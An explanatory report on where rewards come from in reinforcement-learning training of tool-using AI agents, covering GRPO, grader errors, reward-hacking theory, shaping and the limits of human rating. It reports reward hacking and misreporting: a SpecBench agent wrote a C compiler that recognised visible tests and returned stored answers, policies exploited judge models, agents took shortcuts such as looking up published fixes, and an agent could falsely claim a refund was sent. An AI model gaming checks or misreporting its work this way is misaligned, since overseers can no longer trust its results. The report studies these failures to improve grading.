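# Where the reward comes from when AI agents are trained: human ratings, programmatic graders and execution traces

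## How a reward trains an agent that uses tools

In this report, an AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools. It searches the web, runs commands, edits files or sends requests to other software, and reads the result before making its next call. Developers commonly train such agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task several times, each attempt gets a score, called the reward, and training makes the behaviour in the high-scoring attempts more likely. The reward can come from people, from a program that checks the result, from the recorded steps of the attempt, or from another language model.

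With this method, developers don't have to demonstrate every task. They only need a way to recognise good work when the model produces it. But training relies only on the score, so the model can also learn bad behaviour that the score wrongly rewards.

### The training loop

The model being trained is the *policy*, a rule for choosing the next action. A *trajectory* is one complete attempt at a task, consisting of the model's text, its tool calls and what the tools returned. An *execution trace* is the detailed, automatically generated record of that attempt, including commands, outputs and file edits. A *grader* is a person, program or model that scores an attempt.

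*Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (Vissa, Mane and colleagues, 2026) describes a small version of the loop, built around imitations of two Atlassian products, the ticket tracker Jira and the wiki Confluence. A typical prompt asks the policy to create a sub-task under a ticket and assign it to a user. The policy makes tool calls, the imitation software returns results, and a short program reads the trace and computes a score between 0 and 1. Correct fields raise the score, while a duplicate ticket or an invented tool name lowers it. After the policy makes between 4 and 16 attempts at each prompt, an update changes its weights, the numbers inside the model that determine its output. The trained policy earned an average reward of 1.00 for creating Confluence pages, compared with 0.35 for the same model without this training. Vissa and colleagues measured this on the handful of prompts used in training,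 so the result shows that the loop drives a policy towards its reward, but not how well the agent would handle new requests.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Reinforcing an attempt means changing the model's weights so that the tokens in that attempt, including tool calls, become more probable in similar situations. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a large Chinese model, describes training that excludes text returned by the tools from this calculation, because the model being trained did not write it.

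### Comparing attempts within a group

Whether a given reward is high depends on what the policy usually earns on that task. A widely used older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), estimates this with a second model of about the same size, which developers train alongside the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, replaced the second model with a simple average. In its method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the policy makes a group of attempts at the same task. Each attempt then gets an *advantage*, which measures how far its reward lies above or below the group's average:

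advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how spread out the group's rewards are. The update makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and an advantage further from zero has a stronger effect.

Two mechanisms limit how much each update changes the policy, regardless of whether the reward was right. The first uses the ratio of an attempt's probability under the new weights to its probability under the old ones. Once that ratio has moved past a set margin in the favoured direction, moving it further doesn't increase the training objective. The second is a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the policy.

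Suppose the task is to fix a bug, and the policy makes eight attempts. The grader runs tests that the agent does not see (*hidden tests*) and gives 1 to an attempt that passes them all and 0 to any other. If three attempts pass, the group mean is 3/8 = 0.375 and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625) ≈ 0.484. Each passing attempt then gets (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 ≈ +1.29, and each failing attempt gets (0 − 0.375) / 0.484 ≈ −0.77.

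Now suppose one of the three passing fixes is wrong. For example, it might suppress the error message in the reported case but leave the bug in place, and no test detects the difference. Its reward is 1, so its advantage is +1.29, the same as for the two good fixes, and it gets a third of the group's upward push. With a correct grader, only the two good fixes would have passed, each with an advantage of +1.73, and the wrong fix would have had −0.58. The grader's error therefore turns a push away from the wrong fix into a push towards it, and weakens the push towards the good ones.

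The advantages change with the number of attempts that pass:

| Passing attempts, of eight | Group mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.484 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

When only one attempt in a group passes, its advantage is about twice that of a pass in the worked example. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes this to dividing by the standard deviation, which is small when nearly all attempts fail or nearly all succeed, so the advantages grow. If the only pass is a wrong fix, its advantage grows just as much. Some developers leave out the division. For its agent tasks, *GLM-5* gives a formula that only subtracts the mean, which still compares attempts within the group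 but doesn't enlarge the advantages.

The policy learns nothing from the groups in the first and last rows of the table, where all eight attempts fail or all eight pass. Every reward then equals the mean, so every numerator is zero, and so is the standard deviation. Since 0/0 has no value, programmers either set the advantage to 0, as *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) does, or add a tiny constant to the denominator. Either way every advantage is zero, and the attempts still use computing time.

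Such groups are common. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a coding agent in almost the same set-up as the worked example, with eight attempts per task and hidden tests as the grader. In three training runs on the paper's unaudited tasks, only 2,365 of the 3,840 groups contained any difference in reward, so the other 38% were wasted. Tasks therefore have to suit the policy's present ability. This may be partly why *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) used relatively easy and short tasks to train a small model as an agent. It found that harder or longer tasks made training less stable and produced smaller gains.

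### False positives and false negatives

A score is wrong if it differs from the *intended reward*, which is the score an attempt would get if someone judged it exactly by what the designer wants. A *false positive* is an attempt that fails the intended task but earns the reward, like the wrong bug fix above. A *false negative* is an attempt that completes the intended task but doesn't earn the reward. If one of the five failing attempts had been a sound fix that failed the tests because of the wording of a message, it would have been a false negative with an advantage of −0.77. Correcting only that score would have raised its advantage to +1.00.

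Both kinds occur in real training data. Zhang and colleagues found a patch to the Python library pandas that passed every test but ignored one of the options it was supposed to handle. In another of their tasks, the tests required a second feature that wasn't in the bug report. Of 40 attempts at that task during training, 30 met the report's requirements and received no reward, and the only rewarded attempt went beyond the report. *Reward Engine* (2026) gives an example from office work, in which a weekly report lists a completion rate of 92% when the source rows give 78%. A grader that checks only whether the file exists will pass it.

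Whether a grader has made an error can depend on what its designer intended. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of automatic graders, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that accepting a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning is a false positive if the designer wanted valid reasoning, but not if the designer wanted only the answer. They also note that the learning algorithm GRPO "amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives", where a verifier is an automatic grader. The harm depends on how often these errors occur and, even more, on whether the policy can learn to trigger them.

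### What is different about agents

Unlike a chatbot's answers, an agent's tool calls can change things outside the conversation by creating tickets, deleting files or sending messages. This complicates training because GRPO's comparison is fair only if every attempt in a group starts from the same situation. If the first attempt creates a ticket and nobody removes it, the second attempt faces a different task. Vissa and colleagues therefore restore their imitation of Jira to its original state every time they compute a reward. They also subtract points for actions that would be harmful in a real system. A drawback of training on copies is that they leave out much of what goes wrong in live software, such as permission errors and limits on the number of requests.

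Agents' attempts are also very long. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how training divides credit among a model's actions, puts them at 10 to more than 100 turns and often 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more. Each turn includes some model text and an exchange with the environment. By comparison, a solution to a hard competition problem in mathematics takes perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 tokens. Yet the usual reward is an *outcome reward*, a single score for the finished attempt, and GRPO gives every token in the attempt the same advantage. In one of the five failed attempts in the worked example, the agent may have found the right file, reproduced the fault and diagnosed it correctly before making a mistake in the last edit. All of those correct steps would get an advantage of −0.77, the same as the mistake.

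The method still works because it averages over many attempts. Useful steps turn up more often in attempts that succeed, so over many groups their positive advantages outweigh the negative ones. But the longer the attempt, the more unrelated steps share each score, and the more attempts it takes to identify the useful ones. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, describes the signal per step in outcome-only training as growing sparser and noisier as the task lengthens.

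A *step reward*, or process reward, scores individual steps or turns. Tao and colleagues designed one for agents that answer hard questions by searching documents. After each tool call, they measure how much probability a frozen copy of the original model gives to the known correct answer, given everything the agent has found so far. A call earns credit if it raises that probability and loses credit if it lowers it. The credit depends on the proportion of the remaining gap that the call closes. On their scale, narrowing the gap from 0.2 to 0.1 earns about 0.69, while narrowing it from 5.1 to 5.0 earns about 0.02. In the basic version, the credits add up to a total fixed by the start and end points, so an agent cannot raise its total by adding pointless searches. The version they used in training spreads credit over a few neighbouring turns, because a search often helps only when the agent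 opens a result, but this loses the exact guarantee.

Tao and colleagues combined these step rewards with the ordinary outcome reward. The score of a model with 4 billion parameters (adjustable weights) rose from 7.2 to 35.6 on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of difficult searches. That gain is measured from the untrained model, so it includes any contribution from the outcome reward. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* reports a similar combination, with step scores based on a *rubric*, a written list of criteria such as the accuracy of each tool call. Errors in single actions fell by about 20%, and the overall task score rose from 66.0 to a peak of 71.0. Both results favour step rewards, but each additional score can also be wrong. Tao and colleagues' measure needs a known correct answer, which most work done for an employer doesn't have.

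### Where the score comes from

Human ratings reach the policy mostly through a *reward model*, which developers train on the ratings to predict how a new output would be rated. A *programmatic grader* is ordinary code, such as a test suite or a comparison with a known answer, and the score from such an automatic check is called a *verifiable reward*. The check may cover the finished result or, as in Vissa and colleagues' imitation of Jira, the execution trace. A *model grader*, or judge, is a language model that reads the attempt and scores it, often against a rubric. Developers mix these sources. For general conversation, *GLM-5* combines rules, reward models and model graders. Rules are precise but cover only what a rule can express. Reward models give steady scores but are easier for a policy to exploit. Model graders resist exploitation better, but their scores vary more.

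*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to train agents on tasks where a person can recognise good behaviour but cannot write a formula for it. People watched pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game and chose the better clip. A neural network learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the agent's reward. People judged less than 1% of what the agent did, and about an hour of their judgements was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

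In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to OpenAI's language model GPT-3. They had 40 contractors write sample answers and rank the model's answers. They then trained a reward model to predict the rankings, and used PPO to train the language model to score highly on the reward model. Raters preferred the output of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to that of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

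Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) introduced the name "verifiable rewards" in *Tülu 3*. They kept the existing training procedure but replaced the reward model with a function that returns 10 if an answer is correct and 0 if not. They applied it to about 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems and half instructions that a program can check the model has followed, and the gains were modest. Two months later, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reported much larger gains from the same idea, using GRPO and much longer training. Its first model, trained with rewards for correct answers and proper formatting, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME, an American mathematics competition. DeepSeek's researchers avoided reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training. They still needed reward models for general requests, but for the same reason used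 them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

According to Zhang, developers began training agents this way in 2024, and the practice spread widely in 2025. By February 2026, the developers of GLM-5 had built more than 10,000 software and terminal tasks with automatic checks. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding agent from the company Cursor, describes tasks that would take a person hours as the next aim. Coding suits this kind of training because tests can decide the reward. *Reward Engine* observes that much other office work, such as reconciling spreadsheets or drafting a report from a folder of mixed files, comes with no reward because many different results would be acceptable.

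## Why a reward is hard to match to intent

For example, an online shop might train an agent to answer refund requests. The agent can look up customers and orders, issue refunds and write replies. The shop tells it to refund customers entitled to a refund under its returns policy, and to pay back exactly what they paid. Training the agent requires a grader, but every obvious grader gives full reward to some attempt that the shop would reject.

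Customer ratings can reward an unjustified refund, because a customer who returns a jacket long after the deadline and still gets the money will probably leave a high rating. A program could compare the shop's database after the attempt with the correct final state. That check would pass an agent that paid the right refund after reading another customer's record, because reading a record leaves the database unchanged. A rule applied to the execution trace could require the agent to look up the order and then the returns policy before paying. An agent could follow those steps and still refund $90 for a jacket that cost $60 after a discount.

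### Three gaps between reward and intent

The shop never told the agent to stay out of other customers' records. It would object if it found out the agent had looked at them, but a grader built from the written instruction won't check whether it did. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a report on training coding agents by the developers of the Qwen models, describes this as the normal situation. People often can't spell out everything they expect until they see a result that violates it, and such results are hard to list in advance. The report's examples of poor coding tasks include instructions of only a few words and instructions that refer to a private Slack discussion the agent can't read.

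The shop did state the refund amount, but the rule on the order of steps doesn't measure it. The Qwen team found the same fault in coding tasks, where some tests checked functions unrelated to the request. Others required a misspelling in the output, so they would also reject a correct fix. Some wishes are both unstated and unmeasured. The shop had no written privacy rule, and a check of the final database couldn't have detected a breach of one.

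Training then widens the gap between reward and intent when unintended behavior helps the agent earn the reward. Suppose the agent opens a stranger's record once in a thousand attempts, and this has no effect on whether the refund comes out right. Training on the database check gives the agent no systematic push to do so more often. But if browsing records by surname finds the right order more reliably than asking the customer, the attempts that do it succeed more often and get positive advantages, so training makes browsing more common.

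Reward can rise in this way while the work gets worse. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) work out when this happens in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, for a grader that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Training increases the number of accepted attempts, but it can also increase the share of accepted attempts that are wrong. Correctness falls when the second effect outweighs the first. Suppose 40% of attempts pass and a tenth of those are wrong, so 36% of all attempts are correct. If training raises the pass rate to 60% but half of the passing attempts are wrong, the average reward rises by half while the share of correct attempts falls to 30%.

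A reward can be wrong because the grader checked for the wrong thing or because it misjudged the evidence. The rule on the order of steps correctly found three steps in sequence, but that was the wrong criterion. If the shop now asks a model grader whether the refund equals the amount paid, and the grader misreads the invoice and passes the $90, the criterion is right but the verdict is wrong. A stronger grader, or several gradings of the same attempt, can reduce wrong verdicts. Neither helps with a wrong criterion, which a more accurate grader only applies more consistently, so someone has to compare the criterion with what the shop wants.

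Judging whether a task's tests match its instruction is difficult even with the instruction at hand. The Qwen team had a language model inspect coding tasks and judge separately whether the instruction was clear and whether the tests matched it. The team compared these judgements with human labels using F1, which counts both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 100. Across five versions of the inspector, F1 was 91 to 95 for clarity but only 75 to 81 for the match between tests and instruction.

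### When one reward can stand in for another

How close does a reward have to be to the intended one before it is safe to train on? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a strict answer. They write J(π) for the value of a policy π, which is the total reward it earns on average, with later rewards discounted. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ are *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies Π, if Π contains two policies π and π′ such that

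J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Two rewards are *unhackable* if no change of policy within Π that raises the value under one lowers it under the other. Such a pair is uninteresting if the rewards are *equivalent*, meaning that they rank all the policies in Π identically, or if one of them is *trivial*, meaning that it gives every policy the same value.

Suppose half of all refund requests are justified. The intended reward is 1 for refunding a justified request, −1 for refunding an unjustified one and 0 for declining. A lenient grader has the right idea but deducts only 0.5 for an unjustified refund. The customer's rating is 1 for any refund and 0 for a refusal. Four simple policies then have these average rewards:

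| Policy | Intended reward | Lenient grader | Customer rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund only justified requests | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Refund everybody | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Refund nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refund only unjustified requests | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0.5 |

The customer rating and the intended reward are hackable because they rank the first two policies in opposite orders. The lenient grader and the intended reward are unhackable on these four policies. The grader gives different scores to two policies that the intended reward scores equally, but it never reverses the intended reward's order.

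If the agent acts with probabilities, as a language model does, the set of possible policies grows, and this makes the same two rewards hackable. Suppose policy A refunds 90% of justified requests and 10% of unjustified ones, while policy B refunds all justified requests and 25% of unjustified ones. The intended reward is higher for A (0.40 against 0.375), but the lenient grader's reward is higher for B (0.4375 against 0.425).

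Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues generalizes this. In any environment, if a set of policies contains an open set, then any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on that set are equivalent on it. A set contains an open set if it includes some policy for which every sufficiently small change to the action probabilities gives another policy in the set. The set of all policies meets this condition.

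The theorem holds because a policy's value is linear in its *visit counts*, which measure how often the policy reaches each state and takes each action there. The value is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action. If two such value functions don't rank all policies identically, and neither is constant, there is a direction in which one rises and the other falls, and an open set of policies has room for a small step that way. Looking only at policies that already do well doesn't help, because the theorem also covers the set of all policies within a fixed margin of the best value. It covers the set of all nearly deterministic policies too.

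The result is different for finite sets of policies. According to Theorem 2 in the paper, if at least two policies in such a set have different visit counts, then for any reward R₁ there is a non-trivial R₂ that is unhackable with R₁ but not equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that this condition is slightly too weak, and that the policies' visit counts must also not all lie on one line. The added condition excludes only special cases, the simplest being a set of two policies. If R₁ ranks one above the other, any reward that distinguishes them either gives the same ranking, which makes it equivalent to R₁, or reverses it, which makes the pair of rewards hackable.

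The finite result guarantees that some safe substitute exists, but not that a particular grader is one. The customer rating fails on a set of only four policies. The paper gives the example of a cleaning robot and three rooms that matter equally. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but a reward for the attic alone is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both of the other rooms. In this example, the designer can leave rooms out of the reward only if together they matter no more than any single room it includes.

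It is unclear which theorem applies to a language model. The model chooses its actions probabilistically, so its possible policies are not a finite list in any useful sense. But a network with a fixed number of weights can represent only some conceivable policies, and these may not contain an open set. For infinite policy sets that contain no open set, Skalse and colleagues give one example that permits a non-trivial substitute reward and another in which the substitute they try fails. Their proofs also assume finitely many states and actions.

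A hackable reward also doesn't always lead to reward hacking. Skalse and colleagues write that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking", and call their own definition arguably too strict because it counts a reversal even if training would never encounter it. *The Verification Horizon* cites this work when it calls reward hacking an inevitable consequence of sustained optimisation, which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports. The lenient grader is a counterexample. A policy could get worse for a while by moving from A to B, but the grader still gives its highest reward to the policy that refunds only justified requests.

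*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a definition that treats this case differently. It considers only rewards that correlate with the intended reward under a base policy, such as the agent the shop already uses. Such a reward is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less of the intended reward than the base policy does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. With A as the base policy, the lenient grader is no longer hackable, because the policy that maximises it earns an intended reward of 0.5, against A's 0.40. The customer rating is still hackable, because the policy that maximises it refunds everybody and earns 0. Yet under A the ratings correlate with the intended reward at about 0.69, so a shop that compared them with its own judgement before training would have found them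 fairly reliable.

### Bonuses that leave the goal unchanged

If the agent rarely completes a refund correctly, the shop may want to reward partial progress. *Reward shaping* means adding such rewards to the original reward, and a careless addition can change which policy earns the most. Suppose a correct refund earns 1, and the shop adds 0.2 each time the agent looks up an order. An agent that looks up the same order ten times earns 2 from the lookups alone.

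Klassen (2016), in a set of lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recounts a 1998 experiment that rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise riding away from it. The cyclist learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. The slides illustrate the fault with a numerical example. Each move has a reward of -1, reaching the goal adds 100, and each move in the right direction adds 3. A move forward therefore earns 2 and a move back loses 1, so an agent gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, without limit.

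Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer chooses a *potential* Φ, which assigns a number to every state, and adds the following reward whenever action a takes the agent from state s to state s′:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies the value of a reward for each step of delay. Without discounting, γ is 1 and the bonus is the change in potential. The cyclist now loses 3 for every move back, so going in a circle earns no bonus overall.

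Suppose the refund agent's potential is 0 at the start, 0.2 once it has found the order, 0.5 once it has also checked the policy, and 0 when the attempt ends. Finding the order gives a bonus of 0.2, checking the policy gives 0.3, and ending the attempt then gives −0.5. A second lookup gives nothing because it doesn't change the potential. The bonuses add up to zero whatever the agent does. With discounting, the intermediate potentials still cancel, and the discounted total is −Φ(s₀), where Φ(s₀) is the potential of the starting state. The agent's actions can't change that total, so shaping can't change which policy is best.

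The proof in Klassen's slides reaches the same result one decision at a time. Let Q(s, a) be the most the agent can expect to earn if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. Shaping changes this to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Every action available in s loses the same amount, so the best one remains the best. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any change other than shaping, multiplying the reward by a positive constant or adding a constant to it can make a worse policy the best one in some environment. A designer who knows more about a particular task has more freedom, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) works out all the changes that preserve that task's best policies.

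In GRPO training, if every attempt in a group starts from the same state and gets one total score, undiscounted shaping adds the same constant to every score, and subtracting the group mean removes it. Shaping can therefore affect training only if the algorithm gives credit to individual steps, as it does with the search rewards of Tao and colleagues.

Shaping also preserves the optimal policy under the original reward even if that reward is wrong. If the shop trains on customer ratings, the highest-scoring policy is to refund everybody, and a well-chosen potential only helps the agent find that policy sooner.

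### The written reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) assume that the designer has left something out, so they treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants rather than as its definition. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour the designer would truly consider good in the environment they had in mind. In other environments, the written reward is much weaker evidence of what the designer wants.

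Suppose the shop wrote its reward while testing the agent on a copy of the database with a single customer. In that copy, a reward that penalises reading other customers' records would have led to the same behaviour as a simpler one without the penalty. Choosing the simpler reward is therefore no evidence that the shop is indifferent to privacy. In the full database, an agent that reasons this way would treat the value of opening another customer's record as unknown, and could avoid opening it or ask first.

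Formally, each trajectory ξ has a list of features φ(ξ), such as the number of steps on grass, and a reward is a list of weights on those features. Let w̃ be the weights the designer wrote, w* the true ones, and M̃ the environment the designer had in mind. The probability of writing w̃ is then

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[w*·φ(ξ)])

where the average E is over the trajectories of an agent that follows w̃ in M̃, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this around and gives a probability for every candidate w*, given the w̃ that the designer wrote.

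Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea on grid maps. The designer's map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the written reward favoured reaching a target and staying off the grass. The test maps also contained 5% lava, which the designer had forgotten. An agent that followed the written reward literally often walked through the lava. Their agent sampled several rewards the designer might have meant and planned for the worst of them. It reliably avoided the lava when it could recognise lava as a separate kind of ground. The method still helped when the agent had only raw sensor readings and no label for lava. It worked less well when a classifier had first sorted every square into one of the known types, because the written reward then no longer depended linearly on the sensor readings, which made it harder to infer what else the designer might have meant.

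Because the method plans for the worst case, the agent avoids everything unfamiliar, including a giant pot of gold in the paper's example. The refund agent might likewise refuse to use a new tool that would settle complaints faster. The method also requires solving a planning problem for many possible rewards, which is feasible on a small grid but hardly feasible for an agent that writes hundreds of thousands of tokens.

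A more basic limit is that the true reward, or something close to it, has to be among the candidates. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, notes that the candidates need not be rewards that the designer could have written. But if an agent's features don't record whose file it opened, it can't consider a privacy penalty. The simple model of the designer also treats mistakes as independent accidents, whereas a shop that judges its agent by customer satisfaction makes the same mistake every time.

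### Tests that check one feature at a time

For software, researchers can measure part of the gap between a grader and a written specification. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) does this with 30 programming tasks, from a parser for the JSON data format (about 1,500 lines of code in the reference solution) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000). Each task has a written specification, visible tests that check one feature at a time, and held-out tests that combine the same features. The agent can run the visible tests as often as it likes. For a database, the visible tests cover joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, and a held-out test requires all three in one query. A refund agent could fail in the same way if it handled discounted orders and partial returns correctly but not a partial return from a discounted order.

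The measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

The specification requires every combination in the held-out tests, and the reference solution passes both the visible and held-out tests. Nearly every agent came close to a perfect score on the visible tests, but held-out scores varied widely, and the gap between the two scores grew with the size of the task. At the 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, the gap rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation, though (R² = 0.21).

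Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and held-out test scores reward hacking, but most of it had a less deliberate cause, typically that the agent built each feature separately, without the shared structure the features needed to work together. One database passed all the visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones. Deliberate exploits were rare. The most extreme was a C compiler that didn't compile anything. It recognised the visible test programs and returned stored answers, scoring 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the held-out ones. The search procedure around the agent kept the version with the higher visible score, so the exploit replaced the real compiler through selection alone, without any training.

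Adding visible tests of combinations had mixed effects. The gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9, although that task has only 11 held-out tests, so each counts for nine points. The gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler and hardly changed on several other tasks. Some combinations are hard to program, so part of the gap reflects limited ability rather than a misleading score.

People can leave the same kind of gap. The researchers also tested a 186,000-line C compiler that an Anthropic model had written under continuous human supervision, using an established suite of more than 900 test programs. The compiler passed 97.8% of the benchmark's visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all the failures were invalid programs that it compiled instead of rejecting. The established suite contains only valid programs, so its results were correct but didn't show whether the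 compiler would reject invalid ones. Half of the held-out tests came from that same suite, so the 14.5-point gap probably understates the problem.

### Three yardsticks for a grader

*The Verification Horizon* compares graders on three criteria. *Scalability* is whether a grader can produce scores cheaply enough for training. *Faithfulness* is how much of the user's real intent the score reflects. *Robustness* is whether the grader's judgements stay reliable on varied and adversarial inputs, and as the policy trained against it keeps improving. The paper claims that most existing graders meet only two of the three. Tests are scalable and fairly robust but capture only a small part of the user's intent. Language models used as judges are scalable and faithful but can be exploited. Expert review is faithful and robust but too expensive to scale.

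The report's own results suggest that saying tests meet even two of the yardsticks is generous. The report describes a coding agent that was trained with tests as the only reward and then evaluated on three sets of tasks. On average, 40% of attempts passed without a suspicious step. Another 29% passed but took a shortcut that a monitor flagged, such as looking up the published fix, so about two in five passes were suspect. Some of those attempts might have succeeded without the shortcut, but the results are weak support for calling tests robust. They also show that the yardsticks overlap, because a test that ignores how the agent found the fix is unfaithful from the start and stops being robust once the agent learns to exploit this.

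Evidence is mixed on whether language-model judges match human judgment. The Qwen team had language models score web pages from eight models on 671 tasks, using detailed rubrics. The judges ranked the eight models much as people did, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.91. But when comparing two pages, they agreed with people only 34% to 41% of the time. Guessing would achieve about a third even if ties counted as a third possible outcome. This pairwise agreement matters more for group-based training, which depends on telling apart attempts at the same task. The team also reports that the judges could be exploited. When they scored source code and screenshots during training, the policy learned to write longer and longer code. A judge that operated the page in a browser avoided this and led to better results, but this check is more complicated and expensive to run.

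The report uses professional developers' reactions to a coding assistant, collected from 125,528 work sessions, though it doesn't measure expert review. The size of this collection suggests that human judgement can scale when it is a by-product of ordinary use. The report calls users the most faithful graders, because the intent is theirs. Yet its labels record separately whether the user was pleased and whether the user's reaction was fair, since users sometimes reject work that did exactly what they had asked. Refunds add a further difficulty, because the customer gives the rating but the shop's intent is the one that counts. A high rating for an unjustified refund accurately reflects what the customer wanted, but the shop wrote the returns policy and pays for the refund.

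## Human ratings and user feedback

Two main groups of people judge an agent's work. Paid raters compare or score attempts according to a developer's instructions. Users react to work they asked for, with a thumbs-up, a complaint or their next request. Neither group can judge every attempt in a training run, so developers have to use a limited number of judgements to evaluate a much larger number of attempts.

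### From comparisons to a score

Raters could score each attempt out of ten, but one rater's 7 may be another's 5. Comparisons avoid this problem because the rater only has to say which of two attempts is better. Ranking four attempts gives six comparisons.

To turn comparisons into scores, developers commonly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The reward model gives attempts A and B the scores r_A and r_B, and the formula converts these into the probability that a rater prefers A:

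P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose the reward model scores two replies from the refund agent at 1.5 and 0.5. The difference is 1, which the formula converts to a 73% probability that a rater will prefer the first reply. Training minimises −log P, where P is the predicted probability of the choice the rater made. This loss is 0.31 if the rater chose the first reply and 1.31 if they chose the second. Training adjusts the scores in proportion to the predicted probability of the choice the rater didn't make, so the less expected choice changes them almost three times as much. Adding 10 to every score would change nothing, because the formula uses only the difference between scores.

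The fitted difference depends on how many raters prefer an attempt, not on how much better it is. Suppose nine in ten raters prefer a polite reply to a blunt one that is otherwise the same. The best-fitting difference is log(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.20. Now suppose one of two replies refunds $90 for the jacket that cost $60. If two in ten raters notice and the other eight choose at random, the correct reply wins 60% of the time, and the difference is log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. If the two effects add up, a polite reply with the wrong amount scores 1.79 more than a blunt reply with the right one.

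Once the fitted model supplies the reward, no person looks at most of the attempts.

### What a rater of an agent can see

An agent's final message may misdescribe what its tool calls changed. The refund agent can write "your refund is on its way" after the payment tool has returned an error. A rater would need to check a long execution trace to notice.

In *TRAIL* (2025), annotators marked every error in agents' traces. Annotating a trace from a coding task took 40 minutes on average, and four rounds of checking by other researchers brought the total to about two hours. The three training runs of Zhang and colleagues described earlier comprised 3,840 groups of eight attempts. At 40 minutes per attempt, people would need 20,480 hours to annotate them all, or about ten years of full-time work. Giving only a simple verdict would be quicker, but even at five minutes per attempt it would take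 2,560 hours. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of 1,794 coding attempts with more than 63,000 steps, calls purely manual labelling prohibitively expensive. In that study, a language model drafted the labels and two people checked each one.

Judging only the finished product can still take a long time. For *GDPval* (2025), experts compared pieces of work from their own occupations without knowing who or what had produced them. Comparisons took more than an hour on average, and the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time.

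Raters agree more often on narrower questions. In *MKA* (2026), a test of agents on professional tasks, people judged whether a piece of work met one specific criterion at a time, and 99.8% of pairs of verdicts matched. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) reports agreement of 89% to 99% on whether an agent operating a computer had completed its task. The tasks and raters differ between these studies, so the comparison is rough. Some of the agreement is also due to chance. A statistic called Cohen's κ corrects for this:

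κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Raters agreed on 98.6% of attempts by one of the computer-operating agents, but κ was 0.86. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 90% agreement, which happens when nearly all attempts get the same verdict.

Judging single steps is harder. For *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), experts labeled 8,509 steps as helpful, neutral or harmful. In pilot studies, complex tool use made the experts less consistent, so the researchers gave them official solutions and labels suggested by three language models. With this help, two experts agreed on 89.1% of steps (κ = 0.767). The final labels matched each model's suggestions only 67% to 72% of the time, so the experts weren't simply copying. But a developer who trains an agent on new office work usually has no official solution to give the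 raters.

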